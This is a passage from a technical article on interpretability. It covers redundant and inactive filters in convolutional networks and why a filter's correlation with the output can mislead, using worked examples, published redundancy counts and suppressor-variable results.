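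These symmetries have little effect on filter-output correlation, because reordering only changes the labels on the curves and Pearson's r ignores scale. A readout weight is a less reliable measure of importance, since [1, −1] with a weight of 4 is equivalent to [2, −2] with a weight of 2. Rescaling also makes the squared penalty less useful for choosing between copies. If the penalty covers both kernels and readout weights, and the two can be scaled in opposite directions within each copy, then every split of the weight of 4 into non-negative parts between the copies has the same minimum penalty.

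When reordering and rescaling are the only symmetries, a network's function determines what each filter does, up to its label and scale. Zhao and colleagues cite a proof by Petzka and colleagues that ReLU networks with one hidden layer have no other symmetries, as long as no two units switch on and off at the same boundary. The kernels [1, −1] and [−1, 1] violate this condition. Deeper ReLU networks can have other symmetries, and experiments by Grigsby and colleagues suggest that these become more likely with depth and less likely with width.

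These results give some theoretical support to the remark by Jones and colleagues that redundancy confounds interpretation, because roles in the simplest networks are much better determined without it. But avoiding redundancy by training a network of the minimum size is often hard. In one comparison by Martinelli and colleagues, only 2 of 1,024 students with the same width as the teacher learned to reproduce its function, while 72 of 128 students eight times as wide did.

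One spare filter is enough to let two filters exchange roles gradually. Suppose filter A contributes to the output and filter B is idle, with a readout weight of zero. We can change B's kernel to match A's without affecting the output, then shift A's readout weight to B in small steps. At the end, B has A's original role and A is idle, and no prediction has changed at any point. Şimşek and colleagues use this argument to show that one extra unit per layer connects all the reordered versions of a minimal network. For a layer that needs three units and has four, they count 60 families of equivalent solutions, 24 with an idle unit and 36 with a duplicate.

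### Ambiguity in one network and mismatch between two

When a network contains several copies of a filter, an engineer can't say which copy is responsible for an effect. Merging the copies or treating them as a group deals with this. Redundancy can also leave one of two equally accurate networks with filters that have no counterpart in the other, and this problem needs a different remedy.

Spare filters make such mismatches more likely. When Martinelli and colleagues trained several students on the same teacher, the units that copied the teacher recurred across students, while the redundant units had arbitrary kernels. Their procedure for recovering the teacher relies on this difference. The difference is also some reason to take seriously the two features that the pixel CNN and the full graph network shared.

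But two networks can differ without any redundancy. Casper and colleagues give the example of data in which each point is a list of zeros and ones, and the first entry always equals the parity of the rest, that is, whether they contain an odd number of ones. One network could label the data using only the first entry, which takes a single unit. Another could compute the parity with one unit for each possible combination of the remaining entries. With three remaining entries, it would need eight units, all of them in use. Both networks would be perfectly accurate on these data, yet comparing their units would reveal no match. Their labels would differ only on new points where the first entry does not equal the parity.

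The two polycrystal models might likewise stay just as different if an engineer merged any duplicates in each.

 

Neither problem implies that redundancy makes it harder to see what excites a filter, since copies share the same description. Casper and colleagues looked for such an effect by generating the images that most excite eight filters in each part of a narrow network and a wide one. They used smoothness as a rough proxy for how interpretable an image is. In ResNet18, an image classifier, the narrow network's images were clearly smoother only in the last of four blocks, by about 12 per cent. Results for a second architecture were also mixed, with the wide network's images smoother in some layers.

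### When the copies are only approximate

The argument about splitting a readout weight relies only on arithmetic, so it holds for any layer whose outputs go into weighted sums, however well the network has learned its task. Showing that the list of unit types is complete requires much stronger assumptions. Şimşek and colleagues assume one hidden layer, a unique smallest network with zero error, data that cover the whole input space, and a smooth activation function with no symmetry around zero, which excludes ReLU. Martinelli and colleagues relax the conditions on the data and the activation function, but still need a teacher network and an error of zero or very close to it. The polycrystal models meet neither condition, because they learned from a simulated metal rather than a small neural network and their errors were clearly above zero. For them, the list suggests which unit types might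 appear, but other arrangements are possible.

Exact duplicates are also unusual. *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) studies networks that could compute the same function with fewer units, and notes that randomly chosen weights would have zero probability of producing one. Training doesn't choose weights at random, so such networks may still matter in practice. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (Martinelli, van Meegen et al., 2025) found exact duplicates in 10 to 30 per cent of training runs for very small networks without biases. Adding biases removed nearly all the stable solutions with exact duplicates.

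The splitting argument also holds approximately for near-duplicates. If two pooled features never differ by more than 0.01, moving a readout weight of 1 from one filter to the other changes the prediction by at most 0.01. When the readout weights are moderate, the roles of the two filters are therefore nearly as undetermined as those of exact copies.

Merging two similar filters can change a network's output substantially when their readout weights are large and opposite in sign. Suppose the toy network has filters with the kernels [1.01, −1] and [1, −1], and readout weights of 100 and −100. For the patch (5, 2), the filters output 3.05 and 3, so together they contribute 305 − 300 = 5, which is the brightness of the left pixel. For whole-number brightnesses from 0 to 10, the pair contributes the left pixel's brightness when that pixel is at least as bright as the right one, and zero otherwise.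 Neither filter computes this alone. An engineer who merged them as duplicates would get a readout weight of 100 − 100 = 0 and lose the whole contribution.

*Flat Channels to Infinity* shows that training often heads towards such pairs. (The channels in the title are long valleys in the training error, not filters.) As the two kernels approach each other and the readout weights grow, the pair's contribution approaches

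cσ(w·x) + (v·x)σ′(w·x),

where c is the sum of the readout weights, w is the shared kernel and σ′ is the slope of the activation function. The second term is a gated linear unit, a linear function that the slope switches on or off. The experiments used small dense networks, mostly with smooth activation functions, and these solutions had training errors similar to those of ordinary ones. The paper's authors expect the same thing to happen between convolutional filters, but have not measured how often.

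Finding out how far a network could shrink can also be hard. Farrugia-Roberts shows that a network whose weights are close to those of a compressible network is itself approximately compressible. The converse is false, because two networks can compute similar functions with very different weights. Even finding the most compressible network within a small distance of given weights is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. A simple greedy method does give a usable upper bound on the number of units needed. The proofs are for networks with one hidden layer and a different activation function, tanh, but idle, constant and proportional units can occur with any activation function.

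Checking a single pair of filters is much easier. With a linear readout, replacing one filter with the other changes each prediction by the difference between their pooled features, multiplied by the replaced filter's readout weight. An engineer can compute this change for every sample before merging the filters. Even a correlation very close to 1 can't replace this check, because it leaves out the readout weight.

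## How much redundancy trained networks contain

How much these ambiguities matter depends on how many redundant and inactive filters remain after training. Published counts of such filters range from none of a network's filters to nearly all of them, although the highest counts come from training settings that also made the network much less accurate. Much of that range comes from real differences in width, depth and training method, but researchers also use different measures of redundancy, which can give different results for the same layer.

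### Wider layers

Casper and colleagues trained image classifiers at up to five widths, from a quarter to four times the usual number of filters per layer. They used ResNet18 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and AlexNet and ResNet56 on CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten categories. The wider networks were at least as accurate as the narrower ones.

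They counted redundant filters with principal component analysis, which finds the fewest weighted sums of the filters' outputs that retain a given share of their variance. If 70 such sums retain 95 per cent of the variance in a layer of 100 filters, 30 filters count as redundant. To measure prunability, they set random units to zero and estimated how many could be zeroed before 20 per cent of the network's predicted labels changed. In convolutional layers, this test zeroes single positions in the feature maps, not whole filters, so it measures the prunability of filters only indirectly.

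In an untrained network, redundancy and prunability should both double when the width doubles. In the trained networks they more than doubled, except for redundancy in Inception-v3 and prunability in ResNet56 networks trained on random labels. Suppose 40 of a layer's 100 filters are redundant, and doubling the width multiplies that number by 2.5. The wider layer then has 100 redundant filters out of 200, so their share rises from 40 to 50 per cent. The number of non-redundant filters also rises, from 60 to 100, a pattern Casper and colleagues saw too.

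The starting weights affected which kind of spare unit a network developed. The researchers compared AlexNets that differed only in width and in the variance of their random starting weights. With one variance, wider networks tolerated many more removals, while the filters in the last convolutional layer became only slightly more correlated. With the other, wider networks mostly gained correlated filters, and their tolerance to removal grew much less. Accuracy held up in both cases, so two networks of the same design could perform equally well but contain very different amounts of duplication. In small dense networks with 10,000 inputs, the smallest starting weights produced the most redundancy, but with ten inputs the variance made little difference.

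Weight decay, data augmentation and dropout (randomly zeroing units during training) had only modest effects on these trends. Redundancy also grew with width in networks that had memorized random labels, so it is not evidence that a network has learned something general.

A narrow layer can still have spare filters if the task needs very few, as in the three-filter polycrystal networks of Jones and colleagues.

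### Copies in the weights

Casper and colleagues counted filters whose outputs could be predicted from those of other filters. In *Reducing Duplicate Filters in Deep Neural Networks*, RoyChowdhury, Sharma and Learned-Miller (2017) used a stricter criterion and looked for filters with nearly the same weights. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two weight vectors point in the same direction, regardless of magnitude. They linked any two filters with a similarity of at least 0.9 and counted the linked groups.

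In dense networks trained on CIFAR-10, 100 first-layer units formed 91 groups of similar filters, 500 formed 277, and 1,000 formed only 356. With heavy dropout, the 1,000 units still formed only 384 groups. These counts somewhat overstate duplication, because filters are linked in chains and a group can therefore include filters that are not alike. Two filters that each have a cosine similarity of 0.9 to a third, an angle of about 26 degrees, can be 52 degrees apart, with a similarity of 0.62.

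The same researchers found far fewer copies in convolutional networks, even with 1,000 filters in the first layer. Near-duplicates were uncommon in that layer and absent from later ones. The researchers suggest that convolutional networks rarely develop identical filters because they have fewer parameters and overfit less. Searching a convolutional network for matching kernels will therefore probably turn up little, although the filters' outputs may still be similar.

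### Similar outputs, near the input and deeper in

*In situ TensorView* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2018) compared filter outputs in a small version of LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, trained on handwritten digits. The researchers summed each filter's feature maps over a batch of images and computed Pearson's r between the summed maps. Among the 16 filters in the first layer, a group of three and a group of two had correlations of about 0.97 to 0.99. By merging similar filters during training, the researchers reduced the layer to 12 filters within five passes through the data. The finished network classified 99.17 per cent of digits correctly. The correlations may exaggerate how similar the filters are, because summing over a batch hides differences between individual images and digits tend to occupy the middle of the picture.

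Sathish and Sheet (2019), in *Unit Impulse Response as an Explainer of Redundancy*, compared an ordinary LeNet-5 with a version that had ten times as many parameters in each layer. For one first-layer filter at a time, they gave the second layer the feature map from the wrong image. This hardly affected the larger network's accuracy, whichever filter they chose, but affected the smaller network's more. The larger network's filters also gave more similar responses to a single bright pixel. Two different tests therefore indicate that the larger network has more redundancy.

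Redundancy also changes with depth. *Channel Redundancy and Overlap in Convolutional Neural Networks with Channel-Wise NNK Graphs* (Bonet, Ortega and colleagues, 2021) studies a network with six convolutional layers of 16 filters, trained on CIFAR-10. For each filter, the researchers found which images had similar feature maps, then checked how often two filters gave an image the same neighbours. This overlap was high in the early layers and lowest in the last convolutional layer. More dropout reduced it in the middle layers. The measure compares how filters group images, so two filters can overlap strongly without having the same output.

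Safaai and colleagues made the most detailed recent count, training ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2 networks on CIFAR-100 five times each. For each filter, they looked for the smallest set of other filters in the same layer that could predict its output almost as well as all the others together. In the layers nearest the input, 28 to 48 per cent of filters needed only one other filter, while in the deepest layers 67 to 78 per cent needed ten or more.

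In the one-filter cases, which they call near-duplicates, a single filter explains at least 95 per cent as much of another filter's variance as all the others do together. This definition is looser than the name. If all the others together explain 40 per cent of a filter's variance and one of them explains 38 per cent on its own, that one counts as a near-duplicate, although it leaves 62 per cent of the variance unexplained.

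Training seems to spread the overlap across more filters. In ten ResNet-18 runs, the average number of filters needed rose from 3.1 at random initialisation to 4.3 after 100 passes through the data, and the share of filters needing ten or more rose from 7 to 20 per cent.

These results fit the absence of matching kernels in RoyChowdhury's later layers. They can also be reconciled with Casper and colleagues' finding of no consistent relationship between depth and redundancy. Principal component analysis treats a filter's overlap with one other filter the same as overlap with twenty, so the redundancy it measures need not fall when larger groups replace pairs. This change matters for interpretation because an engineer can merge a pair and describe the result, but when ten or more filters overlap, there is no obvious choice of which to merge.

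The measurements by Safaai and colleagues date from 2026, but the three designs are from 2015 to 2018. Their pilot on ConvNeXt-T, a 2022 design, compared filters' relevance to the task with how much of the input they captured, and did not count near-duplicates. Applying the percentages above to newer convolutional networks would be a guess.

### From 25,981 filters to 210

Pinto and Paquette (2025) produced an unusually exact count of redundant filters in *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors*. They trained a convolutional network to recognize students who "game the system", for example by guessing or extracting answers from tutoring software. The input is a sequence of five actions, each described by yes-or-no features such as whether the student asked for help. Training pushes every weight towards 0 or 1, so each filter becomes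 a readable pattern of up to three actions. The network flags a sequence if it contains any filter's complete pattern.

The researchers trained 2,048 filters for 50 rounds, which gave 102,400 filters. They saved the 25,981 whose matches were correct more than 30 per cent of the time. Only 1,359 of these were unique, so each unique filter appeared about 19 times on average.

The 95 per cent figure can include repeated saves of the same filter, so it is not the share of copies in a trained layer. After each round, the researchers reset only the empty filters and those with low precision. The others carried over into the next round, where the program could save them again, so a good filter from the first round could be counted 50 times. Pinto and Paquette acknowledge this, and also suggest that their constraints may have led training back to the same solutions.

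Pinto and Paquette then reduced the number of filters from 1,359 to 210 by removing those whose patterns were more specific versions of other filters' patterns. Suppose one filter requires a help request followed by a wrong answer, and another requires the same two actions plus an answer similar to the previous one. Every sequence that matches the longer pattern also matches the shorter one, so, given how this network's readout works, the longer pattern never changes the prediction. The removed filters were not necessarily redundant in the sense used so far, because their outputs need not be weighted sums of other filters' outputs.

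Even 210 was more than the task needed. The final model used 132 patterns and scored 0.319 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance. On the same test, 13 patterns written with the help of a human expert scored 0.330. So removing every redundant filter from a trained set doesn't necessarily leave the shortest description of the task.

### What makes filters inactive

The best evidence on inactive filters comes from Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018), in *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained a network with seven convolutional layers and 1,856 filters, and called a filter inactive if its output never exceeded 10⁻¹² anywhere in the training data. They varied the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, and the penalty on large weights. Here are some of their results for CIFAR-10:

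| Optimizer | Penalty | Inactive filters | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | L2, 0.00001 | 0% | 10.5% |
| SGD | L2, 0.001 | 27% | 21.8% |
| Adam | None | 3% | 11.0% |
| Adam | L2, 0.0001 | 71% | 10.5% |
| Adam | Weight decay, 0.0001 | 40% | 11.2% |

SGD is stochastic gradient descent, here with momentum, and Adam is an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. The networks in the first and fourth rows have the same test error, but one uses all its filters and the other uses fewer than a third. The number of active filters is therefore a poor guide to how many features a task requires.

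When the ReLU sets a filter's output to zero for an input, that input contributes nothing to the filter's gradient. If a filter responds to few inputs, the training data therefore does little to correct its weights, while the penalty shrinks them at every step. If the shrinkage outweighs the corrections, the filter stops responding. This is consistent with Mehta and colleagues finding almost no inactive filters when they removed the penalty.

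Adam makes the imbalance worse. *Adam Induces Implicit Weight Sparsity in Rectifier Neural Networks* (2018) works out what happens when almost no inputs activate a unit. The gradient is then approximately λw, where w is the weight and λ the strength of the L2 penalty, and plain gradient descent with step size α gives

w ← w − αλw = (1 − αλ)w.

With w = 0.2, λ = 0.0001 and α = 0.1, the weight shrinks by 0.000002 per step. Adam divides the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so a small but steady gradient produces a full-sized step. At Adam's usual step size of 0.001, the weight initially shrinks by about 0.001 per step, which is 500 times faster. In a small experiment in the same paper, a weight that started at 0.2 fell until it oscillated around 10⁻¹⁰.

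Weight decay avoids this division because it shrinks the weight separately, after Adam's step, which helps explain why it left fewer filters inactive than the L2 penalty did. It still left 40 per cent inactive, which Mehta and colleagues attribute to Adam's tendency to learn filters that respond to fewer inputs. In the sixth layer, filters trained with Adam had negative biases, while some of those trained with SGD had positive ones. They left open why Adam learns these more selective filters.

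Harder tasks left fewer filters inactive. With Adam and an L2 penalty, the share of inactive filters fell from about 70 per cent on CIFAR-10 to 47 per cent on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, and to zero on ImageNet. To separate difficulty from the number of categories, the researchers made two sets of computer-generated images of the same 30 kinds of object. The share was 70 per cent with plain backgrounds and 57 per cent with cluttered ones.

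### One layer, several answers

Studies of the same network could still disagree about its redundancy, because filters with dissimilar kernels can produce similar features. For example, the kernels [1, 0] and [0, 1], which copy the left and right pixel of each patch, are orthogonal, so their cosine similarity is zero. But in an image 224 pixels wide, the first filter's pooled feature averages columns 1 to 223 and the second's averages columns 2 to 224, so the two pooled features are almost identical. *Feature Map Similarity Reduction in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Belmekki, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows in theory and in experiments that making kernels orthogonal does not necessarily make feature maps less redundant.

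Filters with identical kernels can also produce different outputs. Two filters with the kernel [1, −1] have a cosine similarity of 1 even if one of them has a bias of −10 that makes it inactive. The size of a filter's weights is also a weak guide to redundancy. In the networks of Safaai and colleagues, the rank correlation between weight size and a filter's average overlap with the rest of its layer was between −0.23 and 0.05.

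Measures that use outputs can also disagree. *ERank in Latent Space as an Image-Complexity and Richness Measure* (2026) gives an exact formula for the participation ratio, an estimate of how many independent dimensions a layer's outputs have:

PR = C / (1 + (C − 1)r̄²),

where C is the number of filters and r̄² is the average squared correlation between pairs. The ratio is C when no filters are correlated and 1 when all are perfectly correlated. Imagine a layer of 64 filters with equal variance, in which every pair has a correlation of 0.5:

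| Measure | Result for the imagined layer |
|---|---|
| Pairs with a correlation of at least 0.97 | None |
| Components needed for 95% of the variance | 58, so 6 redundant filters |
| Participation ratio | 3.8 dimensions |
| Variance of one filter explained by the other 63 | 49% |

An engineer could correctly report no duplicates, six redundant filters, or fewer than four effective dimensions. The participation ratio is low because one shared pattern accounts for half the total variance. The component count is high because each filter also has variation of its own, which adds up over 64 filters. The last row is the most direct measure of whether a filter has its own role, and it suggests that about half of each filter's variation is unique to it.

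Component counts based on covariance, such as those of Casper and colleagues, also depend on the scale of each filter's output. If two uncorrelated filters have variances of 99 and 1, one component retains 99 per cent of the total variance, and the weaker filter counts as redundant even though the other filter does not reproduce its output. Multiplying the weaker filter's kernel by ten and dividing its readout weight by ten leaves every prediction unchanged but raises the component count to two. Standardizing the outputs first avoids this problem.

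Studies also define "active" differently. *Adaptive Structured Pruning of Convolutional Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (2026) counts a filter as active only if its average output exceeds the average over all filters in the layer, and divides the layer's effective rank by the number of active filters. Pruning raised this ratio, which indicates less redundancy among the remaining active filters. But this definition excludes many filters that Mehta and colleagues would call active.

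Removal tests measure something different, because their results also depend on the readout. Casper and colleagues found that in their ResNet18 and Inception-v3 networks, redundancy grew about as fast as width, while prunability grew much faster.

Most output-based counts in this literature use whole feature maps, often treating each position as a separate observation. Filter-output correlation uses only pooled features, and filters with distinct maps can become nearly interchangeable after pooling, as the kernels [1, 0] and [0, 1] do. To find out how much redundancy affects a set of correlation curves, an engineer should therefore measure it on the pooled features.

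## What correlation with the output measures

Overlap between pooled features directly affects correlation curves because each filter's correlation with the prediction depends partly on the readout weights of the filters that overlap with it. A short calculation shows this for a linear readout.

### How other filters' weights enter the score

Let the prediction be a weighted sum of the pooled features plus a constant:

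ŷ = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … + c.

A feature's covariance with a sum is the sum of its covariances with the parts, and the constant contributes nothing. For any filter a, therefore,

Cov(F_a, ŷ) = Σ_b w_b Cov(F_a, F_b).

The term with b = a, w_a Var(F_a), is the contribution of the filter's own weight. Every other term is another filter's weight multiplied by the covariance between that filter's feature and F_a. Dividing the sum by the product of the standard deviations of F_a and ŷ gives the filter-output correlation.

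The toy network's second filter has a readout weight of −2 but a correlation of 0.65 with the prediction. Over the four images, Var(F₂) and Cov(F₁, F₂) are both 0.375. The filter's own weight contributes −2 × 0.375 = −0.75 to its covariance with the prediction, and the first filter's weight contributes 4 × 0.375 = 1.5. The total is 0.75, so the correlation is positive.

With exact copies, different readouts can give the same scores. Suppose F₁ and F₂ are copies, F₃ is independent of them, and all three have a variance of 1. The weights (1, 0, 1) and (3, −2, 1) both produce the prediction F₁ + F₃, which has a variance of 2. Each feature has a covariance of 1 with this prediction, so each filter's score, its correlation with the prediction, is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The second filter gets this score whether its weight is 0 or −2. If F₂ were an inexact copy, with a correlation of 0.9 with F₁,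 it would still score about 0.64 with a weight of 0.

When no feature is a weighted sum of the others, it is possible to work backwards from the covariances to the weights, by regressing the prediction on all the pooled features at once. Near-copies make this unreliable. For two features with a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, the first weight is

w₁ = (c₁ − ρc₂) / (1 − ρ²),

where c₁ and c₂ are the features' covariances with the prediction. If ρ is 0.99, an error of 0.01 in c₁ changes w₁ by 0.5. An engineer with a linear readout can simply look the weights up, but for a more complicated readout a regression may be the only simple summary available.

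### A needed filter that scores zero

Suppose that F₁ = s + d and F₂ = d, where s determines the target and d is a disturbance that has nothing to do with it. In a metal, one filter might respond both to how well the grains line up with the load and to how many grains there are, while another responds only to the number of grains. If that number doesn't affect the stress, the best readout subtracts it:

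ŷ = F₁ − F₂ = s.

The second filter's covariance with this prediction is Cov(d, s) = 0. Its own weight contributes −Var(d), and the first filter's weight contributes +Var(d), so the two cancel.

F₂ is a suppressor, a feature that is uncorrelated with the target but improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. The network can depend on it heavily. If d has twice the standard deviation of s, removing the second filter raises the mean squared error from zero to at least 4 Var(s), whereas always predicting the average would give an error of only Var(s). A correlation curve that stays at zero is therefore not evidence that the network doesn't use the filter.

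The score is zero only if the readout removes the whole disturbance. For the readout F₁ − kF₂, the second filter's covariance with the prediction is (1 − k)Var(d). A penalty on large weights tends to make k slightly less than 1, which leaves some of the disturbance in the prediction. The second filter then has a small positive correlation with the prediction, and a researcher could mistake it for a filter that slightly raises predictions, although its weight is negative.

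### A score that falls while the weight stays the same

Now let F₁ and F₂ be independent, each with a variance of 1, and let the readout be ŷ = F₁ + kF₂. The first filter's correlation is 1/√(1 + k²):

| k | Weight of F₁ | Standard deviation of ŷ | Correlation of F₁ | Correlation of F₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.12 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
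| 2 | 1 | 2.24 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

A rise of one unit in F₁ adds the same amount to the prediction in every row. Yet if k grew with strain, the first filter's correlation curve would fall from 1 to 0.45, which could wrongly suggest that the filter matters mainly in the elastic regime. Conversely, if every readout weight doubled after yield, each filter's effect on the prediction would double, but none of the correlations would change.

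Jones and colleagues infer from the polycrystal curves that filters with a stronger correlation in some regime are "likely weighted more heavily" there by the linear layer that mixes the pooled features. But a filter's curve could also move because another filter's contribution grew. The mixing layer also uses the same weights at all strains, so any real change in how the network uses a filter must arise later, in the recurrent part of the readout. A similar shift appears in the simulated data without any network, where the correlation between a sample's average orientation angle and its stress falls as the metal becomes more plastic.

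Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation of F_a but not by that of ŷ would give a more useful statistic, in units of stress. It is the slope of a straight-line fit and estimates how much higher the predicted stress is when the pooled feature is one standard deviation higher. For F₁ in the table above, it equals 1 in every row.

For the four made-up samples in the case study, the first filter's correlation fell from 0.85 at 0.1 per cent strain to 0.32 at 0.4 per cent. Expressed in units of stress, it fell from 6.7 to 3.4 megapascals. The filter's association with stress therefore halved, and the rest of the fall in correlation came from a wider spread of predicted stresses. The stress-unit version still includes other filters' weights. It also tends to rise throughout the elastic regime because all the stresses do, so it is best plotted beside the spread of the predictions.

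### Where the formula no longer applies

A plot of correlation curves should leave out inactive filters, whose correlation is undefined. Drawing them at zero would make them look like suppressors, which the network may need.

Pooling discards location, which does no harm in the last convolutional layer because the readout receives only the pooled features. In an earlier layer, it can hide everything a filter contributes to the prediction. Suppose an early filter's feature map is (1, 0) for half the images and (0, 1) for the other half, and a later filter applies the kernel [1, −1] followed by a ReLU. The later filter outputs 1 for the first group and 0 for the second, and the prediction may depend only on this output. But the early filter's average is 0.5 for every image, so its correlation with the prediction is undefined.

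A non-linear readout can combine features in ways that no single correlation detects. Let F₁ and F₂ each be 0 or 2 with equal probability, independently of each other, and let

ŷ = (F₁ − 1)(F₂ − 1).

The prediction is 1 if the features match and −1 if they differ. Either feature alone says nothing about it, so both correlations are zero, yet removing either filter reverses half the predictions. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use a similar product to argue that scoring one feature at a time is not enough. (Their printed example uses variables that equal 0 or 1, for which each variable is in fact informative on its own, but the argument works for −1 and 1.)

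There is one case in which a non-linear readout causes less trouble. If the pooled features have a joint normal distribution, a result known as Stein's lemma gives

Cov(F_a, ŷ) = Σ_b E[∂ŷ/∂F_b] Cov(F_a, F_b).

This is the earlier formula with each weight replaced by the average slope of the prediction with respect to that feature. Averages over many grains may be approximately normal, but the two-dimensional polycrystal samples had only 5 to 30 grains each, so this assumption needs checking.

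In the polycrystal networks, the readout passes the mixed features to a long short-term memory unit, a recurrent component that produces the stress curve step by step and carries information forward from earlier steps. The effect of a pooled feature can therefore differ between samples and between strains, so no single number serves as the filter's weight. The correlation at a given strain summarizes these effects together with the overlap between features.

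### Why covariance can be a better guide than weights

Brain imaging provides the best-known argument against concluding from these examples that researchers should look at the readout weights and ignore correlations. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) considered linear models that estimate what a person is doing or seeing from many sensors, such as electrodes on the scalp. Researchers often took a large weight to mean that a sensor picked up the relevant brain activity. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on a map of these weights might cut the wrong tissue.

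One example has two sensors. The first averages 1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other, while the second averages 0 in both and so carries no information about the condition. Within each condition, the second sensor has a variance of 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30 with the first. In the best linear classifier, the second sensor has twice the weight of the first because it cancels noise. Including it raises the correlation between the classifier's output and the condition from 0.83 to 0.92. Yet with weights of 1 and 2, the second sensor's covariance with the output is 1 × (−0.30) + 2 × 0.15 = 0.

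Haufe and his co-authors describe the classifier as a backward model, because it goes from the measurements to the signal. A forward model goes the other way and describes how the signal shows up in each measurement:

x = aŷ + ε,

where x is the list of measurements, ŷ is the backward model's output and ε is noise that is uncorrelated with ŷ. They prove that each backward model has exactly one such forward model. For a single output, its coefficients are

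a = Cov(x, ŷ) / Var(ŷ).

They call this list the activation pattern. With pooled features as the measurements, its entries are the covariances derived at the start of this section, all divided by the same number. A weight describes how much the prediction changes when one feature rises and the others stay fixed, while an entry in the activation pattern describes how much a feature tends to rise when the prediction does.

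To test the idea, Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets from a grid of 64 sensors. They mixed a weak signal with a much stronger disturbance and random noise, then measured how closely each method's map matched the true pattern of the signal:

| Map | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Activation patterns, or each sensor's covariance with the true label | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Each sensor's correlation with the true label | 0.87 |
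| Weights, squared penalty | 0.76 |
| Weights, L1 penalty | 0.65 |
| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |

The weights also varied more across datasets than the activation patterns did. The L1 penalty made the weights sparser but didn't make them a reliable map, since predicting well may require keeping a suppressor.

Correlation did worse than covariance because of sensors that picked up both the signal and the disturbance. The disturbance raised their variance and therefore lowered their correlation, although the signal was as strong in these sensors as in others. The paper also describes a case that favours correlation, in which a sensor picks up a very large disturbance that happens to be slightly related to the target. Its covariance may then exceed that of a sensor with a weak but highly relevant signal.

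The preference for covariance doesn't carry over directly to convolutional filters. Electrodes all measure voltage, but the scale of a filter's output is arbitrary, and covariance depends on that scale. Comparing filters therefore requires some kind of standardization, such as the one Jones and his co-authors applied, even though standardizing penalizes filters that pick up extra noise.

The argument for activation patterns also has a less convenient consequence for anyone who wants to learn about a particular network. A linear model fitted by ordinary least squares leaves errors that have zero covariance with every feature in the training data. It follows that

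Cov(F_a, ŷ) = Cov(F_a, y),

where y is the true value. The correlations with the prediction are then the correlations with the truth, all divided by the same number, which is the correlation between ŷ and y. As Haufe and his co-authors point out, the fitted model adds nothing here to what a researcher could learn by comparing each measurement with the target directly.

The equality is no longer exact if training uses a penalty or a different measure of error, or if the researcher computes the correlations on new samples. But if a network predicts stress accurately, its filters' correlations with its output will still be close to their correlations with the true stress. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) recommends using the model's output instead of the true label, because correlations with the label would explain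 the task and not the model. That is a sensible rule, but it changes the correlations little when the model is accurate. Most of what filter-output correlation shows about the network itself is which features its filters compute, and it shows much less about how the readout uses them.

### Should a suppressor count as important?

Later work used suppressors to test explanation methods in general. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, propose that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical relationship with the target. They distinguish these features from those that influence the model's decision, which can include suppressors. In their example, a model diagnoses a disease from a blood marker whose normal level differs between men and women. Adjusting for sex makes the model more accurate,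 even if the disease is equally common in both. A doctor who saw that sex had a large influence on the diagnosis might wrongly conclude that it affected the risk of disease.

One study tested attribution methods on linear classifiers trained on small artificial images. The pixels related to the label were known, and each method was scored by how well it separated them from the rest. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, activation patterns scored close to 1 when the signal was strong. Pearson correlation came next, with more variable results. Permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures the loss of accuracy, stayed around 0.6. So did LIME, which fits a simple model near a single input.

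The same group then derived exact scores for two features in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023). The first feature is the label, −1 or 1, plus noise. The second is only noise, which is correlated with the first feature's noise. The weights and errors below come from the paper's formulas, using one of the settings it plots (noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a noise correlation of 0.8). The correlations follow from the same model.

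| Measure | Informative feature | Suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Rise in squared error after removal | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Rise in squared error after shuffling | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with the model's output | 0.85 | 0 |

Only the correlation gives the suppressor a score of zero. It does so even though removing the suppressor makes the model's predictions worse.

Martin and Haufe show how misleading the other kind of score can be. In their example, a doctor tests for diabetes by measuring the blood glucose of a patient who has eaten breakfast, so the reading depends on both diabetes and the carbohydrates in the meal. They computed Shapley values, which divide credit for a prediction among the features by averaging each feature's effect over every order of adding them. Carbohydrates received a negative association with diabetes because a large breakfast offers another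 explanation for a high glucose reading, not because it protects against the disease. Their proposed correction requires knowing which variables cause which. An engineer may know this for grain structure and stress, but is unlikely to know it for the quantities that a network's filters have learned to measure.

Gjølbye and his co-authors tried to extend activation patterns to non-linear models. Their method fits a linear model to the network near one input, then computes each feature's covariance with that linear model's output, weighting nearby data more heavily. Their example has three features, s₁ + d, s₂ − d and d, and a label that depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. An ordinary correlation over all the data would give every feature a score of zero, including the two informative ones. The local method gave the suppressor d almost no importance but still assigned importance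 to the other two.

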